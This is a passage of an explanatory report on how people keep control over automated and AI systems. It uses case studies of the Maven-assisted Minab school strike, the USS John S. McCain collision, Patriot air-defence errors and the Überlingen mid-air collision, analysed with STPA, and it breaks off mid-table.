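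Tsamados and colleagues propose a third view, in which human and artificial agents produce control together. They argue that supervision offers only "negative control", in which a person corrects a machine after something has gone wrong. This suits simple automation but works less well for foundation models (large AI models trained on vast amounts of data and usable for many tasks), because they process too much for a person to follow and their behaviour is hard to predict. Tsamados and colleagues want "positive control", in which people contribute to the system's work throughout.

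They set four requirements for such a team:

- a shared understanding of the task, the roles and each member's limits;
- good communication in both directions;
- commitment, so that members keep to agreed behaviour and a deviation stands out;
- conventions that develop through repeated work together.

In the district, the software might flag for the analyst nine of the 50 objects on which it had no recent information. She might enter that a school had opened in one of them, and the software would recheck every other file that relied on the same old record. This would uncover some errors that she could not find by reading files, including a few among the objects she never saw.

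The proposal is attractive, but Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that it needs far more testing. In a review they cite of 76 experiments on teams of people and machines, most experiments took place in laboratories with simulations and computer games. They consider the shared understanding the hardest requirement, partly because foundation models in 2024 were poor at reasoning and planning. Models have improved greatly at both since then, although people still find it hard to predict what a model will do. Tsamados and colleagues also expect an established team to be less prone to excessive trust, yet they report that people trust a machine more the longer it performs well. These effects conflict, and only long-term studies, which are scarce, could show which is stronger.

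### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working in parallel, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff can prepare files long before a war starts.

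One strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though counts differ. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The most detailed account of Maven's part comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. American databases had listed the site as a military compound for years. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base next door, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded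 them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

According to these officials, some users at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions. It is unclear why they thought it would. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the launch.

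Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence that it was, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts also said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

Other reports put more of the blame on people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who rejected the early speculation about AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account of users who waited for a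 warning that never came, unless the two accounts involve different staff or systems. Better software might have prevented the strike if no warning appeared, but another warning might have made no difference if officials were overriding repeated ones.

Each of the three views explains part of this. The tool view focuses on the people who left the record uncorrected, cut the staff and possibly dismissed the warnings. Bode's view helps explain why checks may have lapsed without anyone deciding to drop them, since the users' expectations, the ranking and the pace of work reinforced one another. Tsamados and colleagues' first requirement fits the reported misunderstanding best, because users and software had no shared understanding of who should look for stale records. But clear instructions and training could have fixed that without anyone treating Maven as a teammate.

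Minab also resembles the false barracks in the example. An analyst who read only the official file could have studied it all day and still found a military compound, even though the school was on Google Maps and had its own website. So a reviewer's ability to catch an error depends heavily on which sources she can consult, and someone else usually decides that.

No public finding shows how much Maven contributed. An official quoted by the broadcaster KEYT said that the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the school would have been on the first day's list without Maven, how long anyone looked at its file, or who saw which warning.

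A UN fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Some lawyers dispute the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it in its title, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The dispute is about what the United States owed the people in the building, and resolving it would not show how much of the error came from software.

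Software may also help to prevent such errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some. Such checks would give a reviewer the second source that the Minab file lacked. They could also increase automation bias, because staff may take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. Without that check, he argued, a force cannot know whether its tools are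 making things better or worse.

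## How interfaces pass on, split or hide control

A person can have good information and make the right decision but still fail to communicate it to the machine. Information and commands pass through an interface, which may be a touchscreen, a row of levers, an alarm or a voice on a radio. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) points out that interfaces let operators step in if other forms of control falter or the plan no longer fits events. This works only if the interface suits the task and the operators have learned to use it.

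### What an interface must do

Suppose the woman with ten thermostats gets a control panel in the hall and an app on her phone, and either can take over the heating from the other. To control the heating from the hall, she needs a panel that does five things:

- shows the state of the heating, such as the temperature in each room;
- shows who or what controls it now, whether the panel, the phone or an automatic schedule;
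- lets her predict what it will do next;
- accepts her command in time to make a difference;
- confirms what the command did, and not only that she pressed a button.

Researchers who study teams of people and machines use three terms for much of this. Observability means people can see the machine's status, including who controls it and what their commands have done. Predictability means they can anticipate its behaviour well enough to plan around it. Directability means they can change what it does.

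Operators can have accurate readings and still misunderstand what the automation is doing. The pilots of a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 could read their airspeed on their instruments. But according to AOPA, an American pilots' association, they expected the autothrottle to maintain it, so they attended to other things while the engines idled and the aircraft slowed.

Designers can easily forget to show who has control. If a phone has taken over a home's heating, the panel in the hall may still display every temperature correctly while its buttons do nothing. A resident would probably conclude that the panel had broken and call a repairman, when she only needed to take control back. Sailors on an American destroyer similarly mistook a transfer of control for a fault.

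### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The ships collided at 5:24 a.m. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The board found that the crew believed they had lost steering, although the steering system had not malfunctioned. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces all 27 of the board's conclusions.

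The crew could steer from five stations. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side at one console on the bridge, and another, aft steering, was mainly for emergencies. The ship had two propellers, each with its own throttle. When the throttles were "ganged", or linked, moving one moved both.

On the USS John S McCain, transferring steering in computer-assisted mode took an action at each of the two stations. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without permission from the station that had it. The captain ordered backup manual mode at 4:36, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the American reports, explains that the captain thought this mode gave a more direct link to the steering. Captains of other ships had told him that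 they preferred it too, although computer-assisted mode was the normal one in the written guidance.

At 5:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the speed. He ordered the crew to move the throttles to the lee helm and leave the steering at the helm. This was one of eight possible ways to divide three functions (steering, left throttle and right throttle) between the two stations.

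| Time | What happened | What the crew believed or noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:20 | Control of the left throttle moved to the lee helm, while the right throttle stayed at the helm | They were carrying out the captain's order |
| 5:20:39 | Steering also moved to the lee helm, and the mode changed to computer-assisted | The two sailors involved in the transfer thought they were moving only the throttles |
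| About 5:21 | The ship was turning left, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering | The bridge team accepted that the steering had failed |
| Just after 5:22 | The captain ordered 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller | Nobody noticed the difference for more than a minute |
| From 5:23 | Steering went back and forth between the bridge and aft steering for 26 seconds, and the rudders briefly swung hard left | The team was still trying to regain steering |
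| Just before 5:24 | The rudders were at last turning the ship right when the tanker hit it | Nobody on the bridge clearly understood how the two ships were moving |

Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* cites video footage from the NTSB's report for the exact time of the steering transfer. The NTSB thought someone at the lee helm had probably made the transfer without any action at the helm. It remains unclear who, since the lee helmsman and a supervisor both told investigators they had been transferring thrust.

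The helmsman had been holding the rudders a few degrees to the right to keep the ship on course. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudders returned to the centre, the ship began to turn left, and the helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect. A disconnected wheel feels the same to the person using it whether the steering has failed or someone else has control.

The ship's history of steering fault warnings may have made its sailors more likely to believe that another fault had occurred. According to an account reposted by OpEdNews, a ProPublica investigation reported that the navigation system had earlier indicated more than 60 "major steering faults" and that an internal Navy report called the system "unstable".

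A large red button on the console would have returned steering to the helm, and pressing it was the first step of the emergency procedure. But the helmsman thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer in charge of the watch believed the system was already in backup manual, so she told him to go to the next step. The system had been in that mode until the transfer, which also changed the mode. The board concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

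The McCain's crew had information about the propellers' speeds but did not use it. The left shaft slowed to 44 revolutions per minute while the right stayed at 87, which made the ship turn left faster. On a similar destroyer, the board's investigators could see the propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. But nobody on the McCain was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

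Investigators disagree about what caused the last swing to the left. In Singapore's account, the sailors in aft steering turned the rudders 33 degrees left to test the steering. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* says that the helmsman there took control without checking his console's rudder setting, which was already 33 degrees left. If the Navy is right, this transfer had the same flaw as the first, because the rudders moved to whatever position the new station had set. A system that kept the rudders where they were until someone gave a new order would have left the ship close to its original course while the sailors worked out who was steering.

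The people on the tanker had even less information. The destroyer was not transmitting the automatic signal that identifies a ship to nearby ships. Its crew did not announce the steering problem by radio, but they did switch on the red mast lights that mark a ship unable to manoeuvre. The tanker's master saw red lights, but at first expected the destroyer to pass safely ahead.

### How much the design contributed

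In its 2017 report, the Navy attributed the collision mainly to the people aboard, who had lost track of the situation, broken the rules for avoiding collisions and known too little about the steering system. It blamed the captain's poor judgement for many of the decisions that led to the collision, but added that no one person bore full responsibility. The captain later pleaded guilty to negligence.

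The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the crew's mistakes and the use of backup manual mode among the contributing factors, and found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the sailors' errors more likely.

Soule relates that the ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer steering or thrust between stations. The technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator meant, and the operating instructions had no warning that some actions would unlink the throttles automatically. Sailors could qualify for the watch without showing that they could transfer control. The lee helmsman was on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a different bridge system. Even the most senior officer responsible for this training did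 not understand the transfer procedure. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman had not slept at all that night.

So much else was wrong that it is hard to say how much the screens contributed. gCaptain notes that the bridge system ran for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to cope with it. This could mean that a rested and trained crew would have managed, or that sailors had been making up for a poor design until one crew was too tired to do so. The second reading fits the Navy's own review, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), which found that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment. As at Cali, either better training or a better interface could have prevented the accident.

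### Watching air defences

Unlike the sailors on the McCain, who were steering the ship themselves, air defence crews mostly watch a machine work. They need the interface to show them when there is reason to interrupt the machine. The American Patriot system can detect, classify and engage targets automatically, but its crew can override it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A few days later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot (Stilwell, 2018, *The U.S. military kindly asks you to trust its death robots*). Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, two of which hit allied aircraft. That is a poor record, but 11 launches are too few to show reliably how often the system errs.

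The causes of the Tornado's loss are in dispute. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the British blamed a fault in the transmitter that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, while an unofficial account held that the Patriot misidentified it as an Iraqi missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews alert after 2003, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the manual provides for human override.

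The general who asked for an army review in 2004 had a similar worry. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he thought crews lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed and had an "unwarranted trust in automation". These were his reasons for commissioning the study, not its findings. His point about displays resembles what happened on the McCain, where the propeller speeds were in plain view but went unnoticed.

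In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four systems in detail. They argue that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators went from active control to passive supervision, and now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles". For example, an operator may have only a few seconds to judge whether a symbol that the machine has classified as a missile is really an airliner.

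Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of such a decision, besides the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's judgement. The first two correspond roughly to predictability and observability. The third is also needed because a clear display of a wrong classification helps the operator no more than the false barracks record helped the analyst. Crews also need the data behind the classification, such as the track's speed and height, and enough time to use it.

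The catalogue shows how far automation has spread but doesn't measure how well crews perform, and the detailed cases are all disasters. Hawley reached a similar view from more than 35 years of work on air and missile defence, which makes the general pattern more believable. Still, Bode and Watts probably go too far when they call human–machine interaction at the moment of use the decisive part of control, ahead of anything done in research and development. On the McCain, the sailors' options in those four minutes depended heavily on how others had designed the console, written the procedures and trained the crew.

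### Designs that keep control visible

Designers can ensure that each function has only one controller at a time and that everyone can see who it is. US regulations for steering gear on civilian vessels, published in the eCFR (the online federal code), require a switch with a single lever in the pilothouse. The switch must not be able to power more than one steering control system at once, and it must pass through "off" when changing between systems. The lever's position also shows which system is active.

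On the McCain, only one station controlled steering after the first transfer, but the sailors did not know which one. A rule against two stations sharing control would therefore not have been enough. An alarm at the helm when it lost steering control, together with a large sign naming the station in control, would have dealt with the problem directly.

The same applies when automation disengages. In June 2024 a barge pushed by the tug Mackenzie Rose hit a railway bridge in Virginia, causing damage that the NTSB put at $15.8 million. The mate said that the autopilot had "tripped" without an alarm, so he lost steering without realising it (Professional Mariner, *Mate tells NTSB autopilot ‘tripped’ before tow hit Virginia bridge*). He had an obvious interest in blaming the autopilot.

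Requiring both sides to confirm a transfer is the best-supported safeguard, because the board found that its absence contributed to the McCain's collision. But people can confirm a request without paying attention to it. The helmsman expected to hand over the throttles, so he might have accepted any request that appeared. The message would have to name the function, as in "Give up steering?", and a different signal for throttles would help further.

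Confirmation also cannot always be required, because a station that is on fire may have nobody there to give it. The US rules for propulsion on civilian vessels, published in the eCFR, therefore require that manual backup stations be able to override all remote and automatic ones. A sensible compromise is to require confirmation for routine transfers but let one station take control without it in an emergency, while an alarm sounds at the other.

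The third response, which the Navy chose, is to use physical controls. In August 2019 officials announced that it would replace the touchscreen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones from the following summer. Two levers side by side make a mismatch easy to see and feel. The headline of Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* overstates the case for physical controls, because the board listed the touchscreens as only one of several factors. Nobody pressed the red button, which was also a physical control.

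All this evidence comes from accident reconstructions, which can show that a safeguard was missing but not how many accidents it would prevent. A simulator trial could give a better idea of how much each design helps. Researchers could have comparable crews use each design, transfer control of a function without telling them, and measure how long they take to identify who controls it. The trial should include tired crews, because the McCain's crew was tired and a design that works only for rested crews would not have helped them much.

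### How many stations to have

A single steering station would make it clear who was steering a ship, but one fire or broken cable could then leave the ship without steering. The same federal code requires some vessels to have two independent means of controlling each engine, although eCFR's *Propulsion engine control systems* exempts vessels with several engines if each engine has its own remote control.

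Suppose each station fails on one voyage in 100, independently of the others. In 10,000 voyages, a ship with one station would lose steering 100 times, and a ship with two would lose it once. Now suppose that with two stations, the crew loses track of who is steering on 10 of those voyages. The second station is still well worth having, because it prevents 99 failures and adds 10 cases of confusion. A third could prevent at most one more failure, so it would do more harm than good if it added even two cases of confusion. Five stations allow 20 possible transfers, since each can hand over to any of the other four.

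These figures are invented, and real stations seldom fail independently. If all five rely on the same software, one fault can disable them all. In that case, one backup with its own cables and power may protect the ship better than three more screens on the bridge. Designers can also limit the confusion by giving each extra station a narrow purpose and a clear rule for when to use it.

A command from aft steering on the McCain swung the rudders hard left. The crew then regained control of them from the same station, about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

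The timing of a transfer also matters. The board concluded that the captain had increased the risk by rearranging the controls so close to other ships. Several of his officers had recommended having a team with specialised ship-handling qualifications in place before the ship entered the strait, and the Navy thought this would probably have prevented the collision. The captain instead scheduled the team for 6:00, about forty minutes after the destroyer entered the traffic lane.

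## Mapping who controls what, and finding conflicts

On the McCain, only one station at a time controlled the steering. In other systems, two controllers can give the same machine conflicting commands at once. On the night of 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, while a collision-avoidance device in the cockpit told them to climb. The crew descended, but the device in an approaching Boeing cargo plane had told its pilots to descend too, and the aircraft collided. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both people on the Boeing died.

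Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding such conflicts before they cause an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and diagram everyone and everything that issues commands. They then look for commands that could be dangerous and ask what might lead a controller to give them.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts STAMP with the older practice of dividing a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. The older practice works well enough for much electromechanical equipment, but it assumes that the parts operate independently and behave the same way together as they do alone.

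Ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the device in the parked cars, which then stayed on board until enough tow trucks arrived. This happened even though the anti-theft devices and the ferries all worked as their designers intended.

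In Leveson's model, safety depends on controllers keeping the system within limits, which she calls constraints. An accident means that the controllers together failed to do so. For example, they have to control the distance between two aircraft, which is a property of the pair, not of either aircraft alone. Component failures are one of several reasons control can break down.

### Drawing the controllers

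The analysis starts with a loss, such as the death of people in flight. Analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to the loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that two aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation. Analysts reverse this hazard to get a constraint, that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. Another constraint is that if they do not, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, such as a collision-avoidance device, because analysts may then overlook a better one.

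The next step is to draw the controllers, from legislators down to the machine, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, contains enough detail to do this for Überlingen:

| Controller | What it could decide or command | The gap that night |
|---|---|---|
| The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities | Rules for using collision-avoidance devices | The rules were incomplete and partly contradictory |
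| Managers of the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide | Staffing and maintenance | They had not assessed the risks of either that night |
| Zurich controller | The course and height of aircraft in his airspace | He did not know what the devices had commanded |
| Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany | Aircraft in the neighbouring airspace | They saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by telephone |
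| Collision-avoidance device in each aircraft | A climb or descent by its own crew | It received no information about the Zurich controller's instructions |
| Tupolev crew | Their own aircraft | They did not know that the Boeing's device had commanded a descent |
| Boeing crew | Their own aircraft | One pilot was away from his seat when the device commanded the descent |

An arrow in such a drawing means that one controller can send another a command, which the recipient may not obey. The drawing can still expose a problem before any further analysis. Here the Zurich controller and the device both command the Tupolev's crew, but no line connects the controller to the device. Leveson and Thomas give this kind of flaw as an example of what a drawing can make obvious: several controllers can send conflicting commands to one component, and nobody can detect or resolve the conflict.

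### Four kinds of unsafe command

Whether a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances. An automatic brake is useful after landing and can be disastrous during take-off. Analysts therefore take each command in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe in any of four ways:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example from Überlingen |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The Zurich controller gave no instruction while there was still time to keep the aircraft properly separated |
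| Given when harmful | He repeated the instruction to descend after the Tupolev's device had commanded a climb |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | His first instruction came a minute too late to preserve the required separation |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The Boeing's device went on commanding a descent while the Tupolev descended beside it |

The fourth kind applies only to commands that last for some time, such as pressure on a brake. Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four kinds are provably complete. But an analysis can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous.

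The analysts turn each unsafe command into a requirement by reversing it. For example, the Zurich controller must not tell a crew to descend while their device is telling them to climb. This raises the problem of how he would know what the device was telling them.

### Why the Zurich controller gave the instruction

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller or be wrong about the situation. A correct command may also never reach the machine, or the machine may not carry it out properly.

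The Zurich controller misunderstood the situation well before the devices intervened. At 21:30:11 UTC (two hours behind local time), the Tupolev's crew reported to him at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same height 21 seconds earlier, and he did not notice that the two aircraft, then 64 nautical miles apart, were on crossing paths. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on another radio frequency. He tried seven times to telephone the airport there, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

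The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend normally and still keep the required separation. His radar system normally displayed a warning two minutes before aircraft came too close, but he did not know that maintenance had disabled it. In Karlsruhe, the same kind of warning appeared at 21:33:24, and from 21:33:36 the controllers there tried eleven times to telephone him, but the maintenance had also shut down Zurich's main telephone lines. Their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before intervening outside their own area, so they had no authority to act on the warning he had not received. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would very probably not have prevented the collision.

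The controller finally noticed the danger and began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend at 21:34:49. Seven seconds later, as he finished speaking, the collision-avoidance devices commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The collision was 36 seconds away. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the device was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had not acknowledged the instruction by radio, so the controller repeated it, which ended their discussion. He also told them that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

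The controller could have learned of the devices' commands in several ways, but he did not learn of them in time. Equipment existed to send the commands to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated it. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent because the captain was flying alone while his copilot returned from the lavatory, and the frequency was busy. The Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same moment, and the controller did not hear the report. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. An audible alarm sounded at his workstation at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

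The drawing prompts the analyst to look beyond the controller to the people who arranged his working conditions. The roster put two controllers on duty, but the other had gone to rest at about 21:15. This had been the custom on quiet nights for years, and managers knowingly tolerated it. The controller who stayed had also been working alone in May 2001, when he let two aircraft come too close. The maintenance instructions did not explain which functions he would lose. A manager assigned to support him and an extra system manager were on duty during the work, but nobody had told him what they were there to do.

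This account of the last minutes is unusually reliable because investigators recovered both aircraft's voice and flight recorders, the radio traffic, and the memory of the Tupolev's device. *Final Report*, a later review of the investigation, found only minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English translation.

### Which instruction should prevail

A priority rule sets whom to obey when two controllers disagree. In 2002 the Tupolev's crew had several such rules, and they conflicted. Their manual said that visual lookout and correctly following air traffic control were the most important means of avoiding a collision. Elsewhere, it prohibited any manoeuvre against the collision-avoidance device's command. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, but a note in one of its technical annexes said never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. The maker's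 guide called the device a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the air traffic controller came first. Aviation authorities in the United States had published clearer advice, but it was not legally binding on either aircraft.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous ICAO rules differently. So the rules had made the other crew's mistaken decision easier to make.

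ICAO did have a rule to keep air traffic controllers from contradicting the device. Once a pilot reported that he was following its command, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path. But the rule worked only if the controller received the report. In effect, control over the aircraft's height could pass from the ground to the cockpit without the controller knowing, much as steering had moved between stations on the McCain.

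The BFU argued that the device should prevail. The device issues a command only when the usual means of keeping aircraft apart have failed and there is no time to consult anyone. It recalculates every second, while the Zurich controller's picture was up to 12 seconds old. It also coordinates its first command with the device in the other aircraft, which a controller unaware of that command cannot do.

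A pilot may see something the device cannot detect, such as an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio unit that reports its position. That is a reason to allow exceptions when obeying the device would endanger the aircraft, and the Tupolev's manual already gave ground-proximity warnings priority over the device. But it is a weak reason to let pilots choose freely between the device and the air traffic controller. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height or path in the dark.

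A priority rule of this kind also has to apply to everyone. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their devices accurately. The BFU found that the Zurich controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if the devices had not intervened. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed its device, and the Boeing's crew increased it by correctly obeying a command to descend faster.

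### What changed afterwards

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the device regardless of contrary instructions from the ground, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. In May 2004 the BFU still saw a need for uniform and unambiguous rules in all of ICAO's documents. It also asked for the device's commands to be reported automatically to the ground. This would help even with a clear priority rule, because an air traffic controller who knows what the device has commanded can stop giving conflicting instructions.

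The device changed as well. The version in both aircraft could reverse its first command only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending within 100 feet of each other's height, so neither device reversed its command. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that would have reversed the commands. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it produced enough separation if the Boeing's crew obeyed the new command. A later version of the device, 7.1, has improved reversal logic for such cases. European rules required existing airliners to carry it by December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

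The BFU recommended that Switzerland keep at least two air traffic controllers on active duty at all times, add a third for approaches to Friedrichshafen, and plan maintenance properly. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal.

The clearer priority rule did not end the problem. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on two aircraft that had come within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had followed the device at first, then gone back to following air traffic control. A written rule is only a command, so the authorities that issue it need feedback on whether crews follow it under pressure.

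### What counting failures would have missed

The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft, and both devices worked as specified. Among other failures that night, the backup telephone didn't work, and people made mistakes. But even with a working telephone, an air traffic controller and a device could still have given one crew opposite commands.

Counting each safeguard's failures separately can also make the safeguards look stronger together than they are. If the visual warning, the main telephone lines and the second air traffic controller are each missing on one night in 100, independently of one another, all three will be missing on one night in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. In Zurich, however, one maintenance job disabled both the warning and the telephone lines, and the second controller normally rested when traffic was light. If such maintenance happens on one night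 in 100, all three safeguards may be missing three or four times a year.

Engineers who calculate failure rates can allow for a shared cause like this only if someone has thought of it, and drawing the controllers helps with that. The calculation is still necessary, since an airline needs to know how often its engines fail. Leveson's supporters go too far if they treat every count of component failures as outdated.

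### How well the method works

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which no part had failed. In some of these comparisons, analysts studied a system without knowing it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. They also say that STPA took less time and money.

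Blind comparisons like these are much better evidence than an analysis of Überlingen, where everyone already knows what to look for. But the claim comes from the people who developed and teach the method, and their handbook gives no figures. A longer list of causes also isn't necessarily better. A fair comparison would give teams of similar skill the same design and the same number of hours, then count the real hazards each team missed and the unimportant ones it spent time on.

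The results depend heavily on the analysts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to work out the causes of unsafe commands, partly because beginners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. An earlier tutorial, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024), says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. A Japanese practitioner, 向山 (2025), argues that filling in the template for unsafe commands gives some protection against bias and large omissions. This is plausible because the template makes analysts consider commands they would otherwise miss, although it can't identify a controller they left out of the diagram.

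STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts use it to find the worst case, and they can rank its results by how serious the loss would be but not by how likely it is. A manager who has money for either a third air traffic controller or a better telephone system therefore needs other evidence to choose between them. Berger's *STPA Guide* adds optional extensions and links the method to risk priority numbers, which engineers usually calculate by multiplying ratings for how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect a problem is. These numbers can help to order the work, but they are unreliable if the ratings are guesses.

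Berger's guide follows one example throughout, an autonomous work machine. Other researchers have adapted STPA to software that changes its own behaviour while it runs. These applications show that engineers can diagram such systems and derive requirements from the diagrams, but not that they find most of the hazards. The last step is particularly difficult for software that learns from data. Analysts can identify which of its commands would be dangerous, but they often can't read its decision rule to find out what would cause those commands.

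Finally, the drawing goes out of date. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how controls degrade over time, and in Zurich some of this happened within minutes. An analyst working from the duty roster on 1 July would have drawn two air traffic controllers, a radar system with visual warnings, and direct telephone lines to the neighbouring centres. By 21:23 that evening, one air traffic controller had gone to rest, and the warnings and telephone lines were unavailable. To catch this, the analyst would have had to ask the night staff how they actually worked and make a separate drawing for maintenance nights.

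## How the right form of control depends on the situation

One controller could manage the air traffic over Zurich on many quiet nights, but not on the night of the collision. People who supervise weapons or drones also have to adjust what they do, and when, to how fast events move, what else is nearby and how predictable the machine is.

### Before, during and after use

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2021), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the means of control by when people use them and at which layer. The technical layer is the machine with its feedback loops. The sociotechnical layer adds the people who operate it, their training and their procedures. The governance layer consists of the institutions that supervise them, such as ministries, parliaments and courts. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the resulting grid might look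 like this:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
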